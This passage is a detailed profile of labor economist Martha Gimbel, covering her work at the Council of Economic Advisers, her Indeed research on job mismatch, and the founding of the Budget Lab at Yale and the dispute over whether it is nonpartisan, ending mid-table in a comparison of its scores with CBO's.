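# Martha Gimbel: a labor economist's career, from the Council of Economic Advisers and Indeed to the Budget Lab at Yale

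## What is Martha Gimbel's training, and what did she do in government?

Martha Gimbel is an American labor economist and the executive director of the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center. She founded it with Natasha Sarin and Danny Yagan in April 2024, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Doing the math on federal policy*. She has worked for the Obama and Biden administrations and for the Democratic staff of a congressional committee. Between the two administrations, she also worked at the job site Indeed and at Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic venture. Most of this work has concerned the labor market, specifically employment, pay, and how far policymakers can rely on the official figures for either.

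| Dates | Post | Gaps in the public record |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2016 | Staff economist, Council of Economic Advisers | Months of arrival and departure |
| 2016 to early 2017 | Senior policy adviser to the Secretary of Labor | Start and end dates |
| February 6 to July 15, 2017 | Senior economist, later also research director, on the Democratic staff of the Joint Economic Committee | None |
| Between July 2017 and 2021 | Indeed and Schmidt Futures | |
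| 2021–2023 | Senior adviser, Council of Economic Advisers | Months; in post by April 19, 2021 |
| Since April 2024 | Executive director, the Budget Lab at Yale | None |

The dates of Gimbel's two Council posts come partly from her and partly from critics of the Budget Lab. In Statecraft's *How to Wrangle the President's Economists*, an interview from the week after the Lab opened, she dated the first post to 2014–2016. Pinpoint Policy Institute's *Partisan by Design* (2026), a hostile profile of the Lab, gives the same dates for the first post and 2021–2023 for the second. The Washington Free Beacon's *Yale's 'Nonpartisan' Budget Lab Was Founded By Biden Officials*, also critical, places her at the Council for Biden's first two years in office. Nothing in the Council's staff lists conflicts with these dates.

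Gimbel studied classics and economics as an undergraduate at Brown University and then took a master's in economics at the University of California, San Diego, according to *Martha Gimbel*, a short staff biography from Hiring Lab, Indeed's research arm. The biography gives no dates for her degrees and lists no doctorate. "I have never been a traditional academic," she told Statecraft. That sets her apart from most of her colleagues at the Council, where the senior economists generally have PhDs and are on leave from a university or another agency, and the staff economists are generally on leave from doctoral programs.

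Gimbel still draws on her classics degree when she talks about her work. She likes Cicero's claim that the useful (*utile*) and the honorable (*honestum*) are the same thing in the long run, and her usual example is unemployment insurance. She thinks supporting people who lose their jobs is both morally right and good economics, since the whole economy suffers when they immediately stop spending.

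### The institutions

Congress created two advisory bodies in the Employment Act of 1946, and Gimbel has worked for both. One of them, the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), is a small group of economists in the Executive Office of the President that advises the president. It has a chair, whom the Senate confirms, and two other members. Gimbel estimates its whole staff at 30 to 40 people. In a history written for its seventieth anniversary, the Council of Economic Advisers (2016) noted that it has no regulatory authority and few prescribed operational duties. Its economists' influence therefore depends on whether other officials find them worth listening to. A separate White House office, the National Economic Council, runs the policy process and makes sure decisions are carried out.

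The Joint Economic Committee (JEC) is the equivalent for Congress. It describes itself as a panel of ten members from each chamber that holds hearings, does research and advises members of Congress. The chair alternates between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The committee's Democrats and Republicans each employ their own economists.

Both bodies rely on the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official employment, unemployment and wage figures. Its monthly jobs report combines two surveys. The Current Population Survey (CPS) of households provides the unemployment rate and the official counts of workers by occupation. The Current Employment Statistics survey of employers provides the number of jobs on payrolls and average hourly earnings. BLS is independent of the White House, but Gimbel told Statecraft that CEA can help it get money. CEA economists ask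 researchers what data they lack, ask BLS what collecting it would cost, and then argue for that money in the budget process. She gave the example of extra CPS questions on temporary and gig work, which BLS had last asked in May 2017 and later proposed to ask again in July 2023. Without them, economists relied on tax records that few people are allowed to see, or on figures from the companies themselves.

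### Staff economist, 2014–2016

The Council of Economic Advisers (2016) listed Gimbel in its account of its 2015 work as one of six staff economists, and the only one whose sole field was labor. That year CEA published reports on occupational licensing, on unions and wage inequality, and on the gender pay gap. CEA didn't credit these reports to individual staff in the account, so her share in them is unknown. She has described the internal work in some detail, especially the memos on new economic data, which CEA sends to the president, the vice president and senior White House staff almost daily.

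For example, CEA receives the jobs report figures between noon and 2 p.m. on the day before BLS publishes them. A small group argues at length about what has changed and what might be noise. Most of what interests a labor economist in the report is of no use to a president, so the group has to decide which findings he needs. Those go into a memo that he receives before the public sees any numbers.

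Outside CEA, only the president and a very few senior officials may see the figures early, so the economists cannot warn the press office or the speechwriters that a surprise is coming. They prepare their material in secret and send it at 8:31 the next morning, when the president may be due to speak about the numbers within the hour.

Gimbel's own regular memo covered unemployment insurance claims, the count of people filing for benefits. She told Statecraft that its purpose, most of the time, was to tell the president that he did not need to worry about claims and that CEA would alert him when he did. A short reassuring memo could keep a reporter's question from catching him off guard and let him put the matter out of his mind.

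### The Labor Department and the Joint Economic Committee

Government records show that Gimbel next worked at the Council of Economic Advisers and then at the Department of Labor. The Indeed biography gives no dates and starts with her most recent job, so the order is easy to get wrong. The Council of Economic Advisers (2017) named her among the staff economists who left in 2016, but didn't give the month. GPO's *Plum Book* (2016), the government's directory of appointed positions, then lists her as a senior policy adviser in the office of Thomas Perez, Obama's Secretary of Labor. An organization chart in the Department of Labor's *Agency Organizational Overview*, a briefing for the presidential transition, also includes her among Perez's policy advisers.

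Both documents list the job as a political appointment, but neither describes what she did in it. She has said little about it since, beyond joking that she loves the department but that its building is not the nicest. Perez left office with Obama in January 2017, so the post lasted little more than a year at most.

Gimbel next worked for the JEC. LegiStorm's *Joint Economic Committee*, a compilation of congressional pay records, lists her as starting as a senior economist for the Democrats on February 6, 2017. Six Democratic aides had left the payroll the day before, and she was one of five who joined that day, around the time Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico became the committee's senior Democrat. Her title in the records that begin on April 1 is senior economist and research director, and her LegiStorm entry ends on July 15. Her duties there, like those at the Labor Department, are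 thinly documented.

### Senior adviser, 2021–2023

Gimbel returned to CEA under Biden in a role that involved managing economists as much as working as one. The Council of Economic Advisers (2022) listed her as senior adviser in its front office, a group of five that also included the chief of staff. She told Statecraft that the front office imposes order on the rest of CEA, and that she enjoys doing so. She said this is difficult because economists find almost everything interesting. When someone raises a question in a meeting and a colleague wants to pursue it, a manager has to ask whether anyone in the building needs the answer, and whether they need it next week or in six months.

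She also ran recruiting for CEA. The council borrows some staff from other agencies but also takes open applications, and Gimbel, who managed the inbox, insists that people read them. Occasionally a stranger applied for a senior post and turned out to be excellent. She looked for candidates on Twitter as well. When people announced that they had been admitted to PhD programs and their backgrounds looked relevant, she wrote to congratulate them and suggested that they apply to CEA in two years. She had also met Ernie Tedeschi on Twitter, and the two shared an office at CEA for two years.

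### The April 2021 post on wages

Her best-documented analysis from these years is *The Pandemic's Effect on Measured Wage Growth*, a White House post of April 19, 2021, written with Cecilia Rouse, then the chair of CEA. In April 2020 the United States lost 21 million jobs, yet average hourly earnings were about 8 percent higher than a year before, the fastest growth since the series began in 2006. Rouse and Gimbel (2021) attributed the jump mainly to a composition effect, which is a change in an average caused by a change in who is counted, with no change for any individual.

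For example, if five of ten workers earn $15 an hour and five earn $35, their mean wage is $25. If three of the low-paid workers lose their jobs, two workers at $15 and five at $35 remain, and the mean rises to about $29.29. That is a 17 percent increase in the measured wage, though nobody got a raise.

If *s* is the low-paid share of the workforce, the mean wage is 15*s* + 35(1 − *s*), or 35 − 20*s*. Both wages are fixed, so the mean changes only when *s* does, rising 20 cents for each percentage point that *s* falls. Here *s* fell from one half to two sevenths.

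If the three workers get their jobs back, the mean falls almost 15 percent, back to $25, even though nobody's pay has been cut. Rouse and Gimbel were mainly worried about this drop. Statisticians usually measure wage growth against the same month a year earlier, so the inflated average of April 2020 was about to become the baseline for April 2021. Economists call this a base effect. The average was $30.07 in April 2020 and $29.96 in March 2021, so year-over-year growth could turn negative as soon as the next report.

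They also simulated a recovery in which every industry returned to its February 2020 employment by December 2021, in equal monthly steps, while average pay within each industry stayed at its March 2021 level. Only changes in the mix of jobs could then move the overall average. Those changes produced weak wage growth for the rest of the year, possibly falling below zero in April.

Holding the mix of jobs constant removes the effect of composition from the figures. In the ten-worker example, each group keeps a weight of one half, and the mean stays at $25 throughout. BLS does something similar in its Employment Cost Index, which fixes the mix of industries and occupations. Rouse and Gimbel reported that growth in this index fell from 3 percent at the end of 2019 to 2.8 percent at the end of 2020, without a spike.

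This effect was already known. Average wages often rise in recessions because low-paid workers are the most likely to lose their jobs, and the Dallas Fed has explained the pandemic figures the same way, using three hypothetical workers. BLS included a caution about average hourly earnings in its monthly release, which EPI's *Job and wage growth do not point to an economywide labor shortage* quotes. The White House post added an advance warning, which reached the press. BloombergQuint's *U.S. Wages Are About to Sink* has an alarming headline, but the article correctly explained that a falling average would not mean pay cuts.

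Later work mostly supports the diagnosis. The Atlanta Fed's *Compositional distortions to measure of wage growth during pandemic* (2021) adjusted the earnings series for changes in both industry and type of worker. Hourly earnings rose 4.6 percent between March and April 2020 without the adjustment and 1.1 percent with it, so composition accounts for about three quarters of that month's jump. Some of the rest may be real, and 1.1 percent is a lot for one month when earnings normally rise about 3 percent a year. The Employment Cost Index, on which the post relied, doesn't show this bump. Rouse and Gimbel were right that most workers had not received historic raises, but their post could leave readers thinking that the whole spike was an artifact, which goes a little too far.

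When Statecraft asked about the episode, Gimbel objected more generally to people who use a data series without reading its handbook, and so never learn whom the survey covers or how BLS builds the number. She doesn't regard average hourly earnings as a bad measure.

### "Unbiased," and other rules for economists in government

When the same interviewer asked Gimbel about the nonpartisan nature of CEA, she objected that she had said "unbiased," not "nonpartisan." She considers the difference important. She uses "partisanship" to mean an economist's political preferences and choice of whom to work for. Economists have preferences like anyone else, and those who join CEA have agreed to serve a particular president. Bias concerns the analysis they give him. A committed Democrat can still be unbiased if she is as ready to describe the drawbacks of a policy he likes as its benefits.

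She illustrated this with an imaginary plan to give every American family a dog. CEA's job would be to ask who pays for the extra waste disposal, what to do about families who prefer cats, and whether handing out cash would be more efficient. An economist should say so when the numbers support the president's idea, as they sometimes do, but advisers who tell the president only what he wants to hear don't help him.

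The distinction is coherent, but outsiders can hardly check whether CEA economists observe it, because the memos in which they would give a president bad news are private. CEA's publications are little help, since it uses many of them to argue for the president's program. In 2021, for example, it published posts on how Biden's proposals would ease inflation and cut emissions while keeping energy costs low.

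The wage post is a better test than most, and it provides modest evidence in Gimbel's favor, though it is only one case. Rouse and Gimbel applied the same correction to the high wage growth still showing in early 2021, which was flattering at the time, as they did to the bad number they expected later. They also used public data that other economists could examine. Still, it suited the White House to explain away the bad number in advance.

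Her other rules concern speed and error. An academic economist may spend years answering every objection to a paper, but a president who must decide tomorrow can't use an answer that arrives in seven years. Academics also mostly study what has already happened, while officials want to know what a policy would do. Gimbel concedes that "we don't know" is usually the correct reply, but she thinks a government economist still has to guess, as rigorously as time allows, and say how sure she is. Often the direction and rough size of an effect are enough.

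Her example is the supplement that Congress added to unemployment benefits in the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of 2020. Years later, she said, economists still could not tell whether the amount should have been $50 higher or lower. CEA could at least show officials where a given sum would fall in the income distribution and whom it would leave out.

Working this way guarantees mistakes, and Gimbel has made some. She remembers memos that colleagues held back as underdeveloped but that turned out to be right, and others that won general approval but were wrong. The one error she described in any detail dates from March 2020, between her two spells at CEA, when she was convinced that the country was heading into an extremely painful recession that would be very hard to escape. It was painful, but the recovery came much more easily than she had expected, and although inflation followed,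 unemployment did not stay high. "So I was wrong about that," she said. She didn't mention that, by her own standard, she should also have given the forecast an error band instead of being "convinced."

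## What did she study at Indeed and Schmidt Futures?

After leaving the JEC in July 2017, Gimbel became research director of the Indeed Hiring Lab. Her exact dates there are unclear, but she was publishing for the Lab by September 2018, and Copeland Coaching (2019) introduced her as the Lab's research director in an April podcast listing. Indeed's *Global Labor Market and Workforce Trends* (2026) describes the Lab as a team of economists and data scientists who report on labor market conditions as they develop.

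Gimbel described the job more bluntly to Statecraft. She said the economists were there to help Indeed understand the labor market and, "frankly," to win it good publicity by saying interesting things that reporters would cite. That second purpose gave the lab a reason to prefer striking findings, but her main research project there produced a fairly undramatic one.

### The mismatch paper

She wrote it with Tara Sinclair, an economist at George Washington University and the Hiring Lab. They wanted to know whether job seekers fit the jobs on offer. By 2018 the United States had more job openings than unemployed people, and commentators were blaming a "skills gap" for employers' trouble hiring. Economists call the general problem mismatch, the gap between the work job seekers look for or are suited to and the work employers advertise.

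If the economy has permanently shifted away from the skills workers have, growth alone won't get them into the vacant jobs, and retraining becomes urgent. If mismatch instead rises in recessions and fades afterward, a strong economy will resolve much of it. Edward Lazear and James Spletzer had found the second pattern around the Great Recession of 2008–2009. A group led by Ayşegül Şahin had attributed up to a third of that recession's rise in unemployment to mismatch.

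The Hiring Lab published the project's first results in September 2018. *Mismatch in Online Job Search*, a 2020 working paper by Sinclair and Gimbel, uses data from January 2014 to December 2019. *Mismatch in Online Job Searches*, the version by Gimbel and Sinclair that the Labor and Employment Relations Association published in its 2020 proceedings, uses data only through June 2019 and explains the method in more detail.

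Indeed had data on both job vacancies and job seekers. The two economists measured vacancies by the average number of postings visible on the site each day, including those Indeed had gathered from other websites. They counted as job seekers everyone who had last updated a résumé on Indeed in a given month, and classified each person by the most recent job title on it. The site held 64.7 million American résumés by June 2019. Most of its job seekers appear to have had jobs already, and earlier studies had little data on people who search while employed.

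Employers describe their jobs in hundreds of thousands of ways, so Indeed's job titles needed sorting first. For example, "registered nurse" became the standard title for "RN" and "RN staff nurse," and "economist" covered "health economist" and "chief economist." The final list had 6,068 titles, compared with 9 to 36 categories in the earlier studies. In *The US Labor Market Is Changing Fast*, Gimbel and Sinclair (2018) left out any posting or résumé whose title matched nothing on the list.

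### The dissimilarity index

To compare the two sides, they used a dissimilarity index that Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Duncan had examined in a 1955 article on measuring segregation. (The Budget Lab later used a similar index to track AI's effect on the labor market.) It is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

D = ½ Σ|sᵢ − vᵢ|

Here sᵢ is the share of job seekers in category *i* and vᵢ is the share of vacancies in that category. The index runs from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap at all. A made-up labor market with three occupations shows how the index works.

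| Category | Share of seekers | Share of vacancies | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cashier | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Warehouse worker | 30% | 30% | 0 points |
| Registered nurse | 20% | 40% | 20 points |

The differences add up to 40 points, half of which is 20, so D = 0.20. With 100 job seekers, 20 cashiers would have to become nurses for the distributions to match. The formula halves the sum because each person who switches reduces both the cashier gap and the nurse gap.

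The formula uses only shares, so the total number of jobs doesn't affect the result. If employers withdrew half their postings in every category, finding work would become much harder, but D would stay at 0.20. In a follow-up with data to January 2022, the Indeed Hiring Lab explained that zero mismatch means hiring, or finding work, is equally difficult in every category. There may still be too few jobs for everyone.

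The formula also adds the same amount to D for every change of category. A cashier might need a few days of training to become a retail sales associate, but would need a nursing qualification and a license to become a registered nurse. Gimbel and Sinclair acknowledged this and suggested weighting the categories by how far their skills or pay overlap, but left that for later work.

The level of D depends heavily on how finely the researcher divides the categories. Suppose the 30 warehouse workers in the example are 20 packers and 10 forklift operators, while the 30 openings are for 10 packers and 20 forklift operators. Counting these as separate occupations raises D from 0.20 to 0.30, although no person or job has changed. Splitting categories can raise the index or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. As expected, the level in the Indeed data was lower when the two economists grouped the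 titles into 57 broad categories, though the trend looked much the same.

### What "a third" means

Sinclair and Gimbel reported that about 33 percent of "the labor force" would have needed to change job titles in 2019 for mismatch to reach zero. That figure is a share of active job seekers with résumés on Indeed, a narrower group than the labor force, which normally includes everyone who has a job or is looking for one.

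The figure also doesn't mean that employers couldn't fill a third of their jobs. When the Indeed Hiring Lab published the first results, it noted that an applicant without the exact title may still be able to do the work or learn it. People seeking a promotion or leaving school for a first career also count as mismatches, so some mismatch is a sign that people are moving up.

Labels also seem to account for part of it, judging by the job titles that contributed most to the index in June 2019. "Manager" was more common on résumés than in postings, while "general manager," "store manager" and "restaurant manager" were more common in postings. "Server" was in surplus and "restaurant staff" in shortage. Many of those people could probably switch without much trouble. But the nursing assistants who were in surplus can't simply fill the shortage of registered nurses.

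But the national index ignores location, so a nurse in Maine counts as a match for a nursing job in Arizona. The 33 percent level means little by itself, and Gimbel and Sinclair put more weight on how the index changed over time.

### Did job seekers keep up?

In their working paper, Sinclair and Gimbel estimated that mismatch fell from 40 percent in 2014 to 33 percent in 2019. The 2014 figure is less reliable because Indeed kept only the latest version of each résumé, so a person who posted one in 2014 and updated it in 2017 appears only in 2017. The 2014 sample is therefore smaller and consists of people who never updated their résumés. Sinclair and Gimbel got nearly identical results when they dated résumés by first upload, which is reassuring, but that check couldn't recover the job titles lost in later updates.

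They also classified job seekers by the postings they clicked on, to measure what people wanted to do next instead of what they had done before. On that measure, mismatch started lower and fell less, and the two series were very close by 2017. Gimbel and Sinclair concluded that they should emphasize "not increasing" over "clearly declining." That seems right, because in the better data from January 2017 to July 2018, the index stayed at around 33 to 35 percent while unemployment fell from 4.8 to 3.9 percent.

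A flat line could mean that little was happening, so they applied the same index to postings at two different dates. Between January 2014 and January 2019, the mix of job postings changed by 25.8 percent and the mix of résumés by 15 percent. Retail and management titles drove much of the change in postings. No tech job was among the titles that had gained the most share in the 2018 results, because tech jobs are specialized and each title has a small share.

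To see whether employers or job seekers had moved toward the other, the authors recalculated the mismatch index with one side held at its January 2014 mix. Mismatch in 2019 came out only a little higher than it actually was when résumés were held fixed, but it would have risen over the period if postings had been. They concluded that employers had brought back the kinds of jobs that people already knew how to do. The Hiring Lab gives the example of builders who lost their jobs in the recession and applied to shops, then stopped when building work returned. The explanation is plausible, but both calculations rely on the thin 2014 résumé data.

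Employers could still be right that hiring had become harder. Gimbel and Sinclair found that applicants fit the jobs about as well as before, so the difficulty came from having fewer applicants.

The sector results were more mixed. Healthcare had more mismatch than the country as a whole for most of the period, while tech and finance had less. By mid-2019, mismatch had fallen in healthcare and risen in tech, leaving both near the national level. The authors divided healthcare into 289 job titles and tech into 550. Having fewer categories would tend to lower healthcare's index, so fine categories can't explain its high reading.

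They also compared the United States with Canada, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Australia, New Zealand and Singapore. Canada stayed just below the United States throughout and followed much the same pattern. Australia ended almost where it began. The mix of postings changed substantially in every country, from 21.7 percent in Australia to 32.3 percent in Ireland.

In an earlier comparison of four of these countries through 2018, the Indeed Hiring Lab estimated mismatch at between 27 and 53 percent. Mismatch fell most in the United Kingdom, from about 50 to 40 percent, and unemployment there also fell substantially. In Australia, unemployment fell less and mismatch hardly changed. The Lab inferred that policies to strengthen the whole economy would improve the match between workers and jobs. This fits the American results, but it rests largely on a contrast between two countries that differ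 in many other ways.

The bigger gap in the evidence is that 2014–2019 contains no recession. Gimbel and Sinclair acknowledged this and hoped that a longer series would separate the trend from the business cycle. If it did, mismatch might serve as an extra indicator of slack, or unused labor. The pandemic soon provided a test. In the Lab's follow-up, which used clicks and 55 sectors, mismatch rose between March and June 2020 and then resumed its decline, reaching just over 20 percent in January 2022. The rise fits their account, but it was small and brief during the worst job losses on record, so the index doesn't seem very sensitive to slack.

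### The $15-an-hour searches

Gimbel told Statecraft about another Indeed finding, which she and her colleagues nearly got wrong. Several states and cities were introducing a $15 minimum wage around the start of the year, and at about the same time the economists saw a huge jump in Indeed searches for jobs paying $15 an hour. The new laws seemed to have changed what workers expected, which would have made a good story for the press.

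Before publishing, they asked the company's search team about it. The team was delighted that someone had noticed. It had just added "$15/hour" to the site's autofill search suggestions, and people were choosing the phrase because Indeed offered it to them.

Searches did jump, but it would have been a mistake to treat them as a record of what workers wanted, because Indeed had changed what it showed them. More data from the same weeks wouldn't have separated the effect of the laws from that of the autofill, because both arrived together. Comparing states might have helped, because if users everywhere saw the suggestion, searches should also have jumped in states that didn't change their minimum wage.

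Gimbel argued more broadly that raw company data reflect the company's business, and that many economists take such data at face value. Her team had an advantage over an outside researcher with the same search records because it could walk over and ask the people who ran the search box.

The mismatch paper is partly protected against this problem because it uses shares, so a general rise in Indeed's popularity should cancel out. The visibility of other job boards on Indeed had changed over time, so the paper also repeats the analysis using only postings from employers' own websites, with similar results. It then compares its series with one built from official figures for 12 industries, using unemployed people from the CPS and job openings from a separate BLS survey. The two followed broadly similar paths, though the official one was bumpier. Indeed's figures were also available in the first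 week of the month, while the official openings figures came more than a month later and were revised.

The clicks measure is more vulnerable to changes in Indeed's search algorithm. People can't click on a job that Indeed doesn't show them, as the authors noted, so a change to the algorithm could look like a change in what people want. Outside economists would need Indeed's cooperation to check whether that had happened. Both authors disclosed that they had an employment relationship with the company when they did the research.

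### Schmidt Futures

Gimbel had moved to Schmidt Futures by early 2020. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded it in 2017. Its *Frequently asked questions* describes it as a philanthropic initiative that finds talented people and connects them to work for public benefit. Its *Fact Sheet for Partners* (2022) said it worked with leaders in government and business to help promising ideas grow.

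The public record of her work at Schmidt Futures is very thin, and it documents neither her duties nor the month she left, though she was back at CEA by April 2021. Sinclair and Gimbel's working paper and the version in the association's proceedings both list Schmidt Futures as her affiliation, but the research came from her time at Indeed. A Dailymotion news video, *Friday's April Jobs Report Leaves Economists Aghast*, quotes her as an economist at Schmidt Futures. It covered the April 2020 jobs report, which put unemployment at 14.7 percent, and she said that no part of the economy was really escaping unscathed.

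## What is the Budget Lab at Yale, and is it nonpartisan?

Gimbel founded the Budget Lab with Natasha Sarin and Danny Yagan, whom she knew from the Biden administration. Sarin had been a deputy assistant secretary at the Treasury and a counselor to its secretary, Janet Yellen. Yagan had been chief economist at the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget. According to Yale Alumni Magazine, all three owned dogs, met on weekends at the Congressional Cemetery in Washington, and complained to one another about how policy gets made. Those conversations led to the Lab, which opened in April 2024 at Yale Law School, where Sarin is a professor. She is the Lab's president, Yagan is its chief economist, and Gimbel is its executive director.

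All three still held those posts on May 13, 2026, when Pinpoint Policy Institute counted 18 people on the Lab's public staff list. The staff mostly analyze taxes, tariffs and spending, and also track AI's effect on jobs. Foundations fund the Lab. The Ford Foundation's *Core support for projecting innovative budget estimates* records a $300,000 grant for April 2024 to March 2026, partly for work on the long-term effects of policy. The other funders Pinpoint lists are Arnold Ventures, the California Community Foundation, the Heising-Simons Foundation, NEO Philanthropy and Pivotal Ventures.

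### What a ten-year score leaves out

Budget scoring means estimating what a proposed law would cost or raise. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) does much of this work for Congress, and its estimates usually cover ten years. Sarin, quoted in The Fiscal Times' *Former Biden Administration Economists Launch New Budget Lab*, uses the child tax credit as an example of what this misses. The credit reduces taxes for families with children and pays some of them cash. Researchers have found that children whose parents receive cash assistance tend to earn more as adults, and so pay more tax. But a newborn is only ten when the scoring window closes, so the score includes the payments but none of the later revenue.

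Suppose the government spends $10,000 on a newborn who later pays an extra $300 a year in tax for 40 years, starting at age 22. A ten-year score shows a cost of $10,000, while a lifetime score also shows $12,000 coming back. But because that money arrives decades later, it is worth only about $3,700 at the time of the spending, assuming an interest rate of 3 percent. A longer window counts the later revenue, but the result depends heavily on the interest rate and on how well anyone can predict a child's adult earnings.

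Gimbel also wants scores to cover more of what a policy achieves. In Marketplace's *There's a new entrant in the "bill scoring" game*, she said policymakers might care about a child's development even if economic statistics don't immediately reflect it. The Lab has also studied paid family leave, which probably costs the government money and may not add much to the economy, but could reduce deaths among newborns and mothers.

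Gimbel (2026) made a related argument in written testimony to the Senate in March 2026. She cited a study by Melissa Kearney and Luke Pardue, who found that the federal government spent around $5,600 per child in 2019. Mandatory spending alone on older Americans came to almost $30,000 per person. Gimbel argued that spending on children has a relatively high return, partly through their future earnings.

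The founders could hardly have tried this inside CBO, because Congress sets CBO's rules. Phillip Swagel, CBO's director, told Marketplace that outside groups can take a broader perspective and that the Lab's work is a useful complement to his office's. Gimbel described the Lab as partly a "proof of concept" for a wider kind of scoring.

Doug Elmendorf, who ran CBO from 2009 to 2015, compared the office to a referee who can't stop a game to review the video until the rules allow it. He said that not every new method would suit CBO, but that outside organizations could help by experimenting. He was endorsing the experiment soon after the Lab opened, not the estimates that followed.

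### From a deficit to a mortgage payment

In June 2025 the Lab analyzed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the Republican tax and spending package that became law the next month. It estimated that the extra borrowing would push up interest rates, so that by 2030 annual payments would be about $50 higher on auto loans, $860 on small business loans and nearly $1,100 on mortgages.

Gimbel set out the steps of a similar calculation in her testimony, which covered all the fiscal legislation since 2015:

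1. CBO's cost estimates for those laws raised projected federal debt, ten years ahead, by about 49 percentage points of GDP.
2. Each point of debt raises the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds by about 2 basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. That makes a rise of roughly 0.97 points.
3. Mortgage rates rise by the same amount. (For auto loans, the Lab used about half.)
4. A family buying a home at the median price of $426,800, with 20 percent down, borrows $341,440 at the higher rate.

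The monthly payment on a fixed-rate loan is

M = Pr / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

where P is the amount borrowed, r is the monthly interest rate and n is the number of payments, here 360. If the mortgage rate is 6.3 percent and would otherwise have been 5.33 percent, the payment is $2,113 a month instead of $1,902. The difference comes to about $2,530 a year, close to the $2,534 in the testimony, or roughly $76,000 over 30 years.

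The second step is the least certain. *Mortgage Costs Could Rise Under Debt-Financed Reconciliation Bill*, from the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, which argues for lower deficits, compares three versions of the rule. CBO's is 2 basis points per point of debt, while researchers at the Dallas Fed found 3 and scholars at the American Enterprise Institute found 4.5. Gimbel's testimony used CBO's version, the lowest of the three. *The $38.9 trillion national debt is costing you thousands of extra dollars* (Angelo 2026) reported the Lab's own range for the lifetime cost of the mortgage, from $57,347 to $112,640.

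This rule alone does not seem to explain the June 2025 estimate. The Hill's *How GOP megabill fuels debt for future generations* gives the Lab's example as a median-priced home of $413,000 with 20 percent down. The mortgage rate would have to rise by about 0.4 percentage points to add $1,100 to the yearly cost. If rates rise 2 basis points for each percentage point increase in debt relative to GDP, debt would have to grow by about 20 percent of GDP by 2030. CRFB projected an increase of only 17 points by 2034 for a much larger package.

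The likely explanation is that the Lab also modeled the Federal Reserve's response. *State Estimates of Increases in Homeowner and Small-Business Borrowing Costs* (2025), an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes an earlier Lab scenario in which the deficit permanently grows by 1 percent of GDP. Inflation rises, so the Fed raises interest rates, and mortgage rates are 0.23 percentage points higher by 2030. The Peterson Foundation, which campaigns against rising debt, reported that the Lab put the added mortgage cost in that scenario at $600 to $1,240 a year. The $1,100 figure is toward the top of that range.

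### The case against the label

The best-known attack on the Lab came from Scott Bessent, Trump's Treasury secretary, on MSNBC's *Morning Joe* on August 7, 2025. Six days earlier, the Lab had estimated that Trump's tariffs would cost the average household $2,400. The Daily Beast's *Bessent Says His College Made Him ‘Sad’ With Damning Report* (2025) recounts that he replied that the Lab was "mostly staffed by Biden and Democratic alumni" and was "not nonpartisan." Bessent, a Yale graduate, said this made him sad.

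He was right about the founders. Pinpoint counted nine of the 18 staff, including the founders, with ties to the Obama or Biden administrations, which is half and not quite "mostly." One of the nine, Richard Prisinzano, spent 13 years at the Treasury. Obama was president for eight years, so Prisinzano must also have worked under at least one other president.

The Washington Free Beacon found that staff and advisory board members had made 337 donations to liberal candidates or causes, worth $102,675. Their only other two donations, totaling $500, went to an anti-Trump group led by the former Republican congresswoman Liz Cheney. Much of the total came from board members, including Jesse Rothstein of Berkeley, who made more than 150 of the donations, and Jason Furman, who chaired Obama's CEA and has given more than $20,000 since 1999. The imbalance is overwhelming but not unusual at Yale, where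 97.6 percent of professors' federal donations in 2025 went to Democrats.

Democrats in Congress also use the Lab's work heavily. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer cited it in arguing against the tariffs in April 2025. In March 2026, according to the Free Beacon, Senator Elizabeth Warren commissioned research from the Lab on funding the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A month later, two senators introduced a bill to provide such funding, citing the Lab's estimate that it would raise nearly $1 trillion over ten years. The Lab also published a largely favorable analysis of Senator Cory Booker's tax bill one day after he released the text.

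The critics could have made more of the Lab leaders' public statements. When the Lab opened, Sarin proposed a tax plan in a Washington Post column that would let the 2017 cuts in individual rates expire and raise the corporate rate from 21 to 28 percent. At a later briefing, covered in New India Abroad's *Natasha Sarin and the Yale Budget Lab unpack the Big Beautiful Bill*, she called the new law "Robinhood in reverse." Gimbel is more restrained, but she told the Senate that federal revenues were "substantially below our needs." That is a judgment about what the government should do, and many Republicans would reject it.

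### The Lab's defense

Gimbel told Yale Alumni Magazine, "We're not trying to further a specific policy outcome." She said the Lab aimed to change how people evaluate policies, and that voters and officials could then apply their own values to the results. Her account is hard to reconcile with Sarin's tax plan, unless readers treat Sarin's columns as separate from the Lab's reports.

A stronger defense is that the Lab publishes its methods and code. Its Tariff Rate Tracker calculates the average US tariff each day from the official schedule, including the rules for when one tariff applies on top of another. MGHPCC's *The Budget Lab*, a profile by a research computing center in Massachusetts, notes that the code, data pipeline and assumptions are on GitHub. A critic can therefore change an assumption and see how the results change. Pinpoint and the Free Beacon criticize the people at the Lab,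 but neither points to a mistake in its calculations.

The advisory board is less reassuring. The Free Beacon lists the Harvard economist N. Gregory Mankiw as a member of the board. According to LittleSis' *Robert Greenstein*, an entry in a database of influential people, Mankiw chaired the CEA from 2003 to 2005, under George W. Bush. So the board includes a senior Republican appointee, but he donated to Biden's campaign in 2020. Four other members held posts under Obama or Biden, including Cecilia Rouse, Gimbel's coauthor on the 2021 wage post.

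Some people on the right also rely on the Lab, at least on tariffs. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, used its estimate of the economic damage. The Ripon Forum, a Republican policy magazine, wrote that a later study supported the Lab's findings on who pays for tariffs.

The Lab is nonpartisan in the sense that it belongs to no party, but the word is misleading if readers take it to mean that the staff is politically mixed. Gimbel distinguishes between being nonpartisan and being unbiased, and the staff's affiliations are mostly evidence of whether the Lab is nonpartisan. Those affiliations may influence which bills the Lab studies and how it presents the results, and publishing the code doesn't remove that influence. Finding out whether an estimate is biased requires comparing it with other estimates or with what happened.

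### Checking the estimates

CRFB's *OBBBA Would Cost More on a Dynamic Basis, Says CBO* compared conventional and dynamic scores of the House version of the 2025 bill. A conventional score holds the size of the economy and interest rates fixed, while a dynamic score includes the effects of changes in both.

| House bill, 2025–2034 | Budget Lab | CBO |
|---|---|---|
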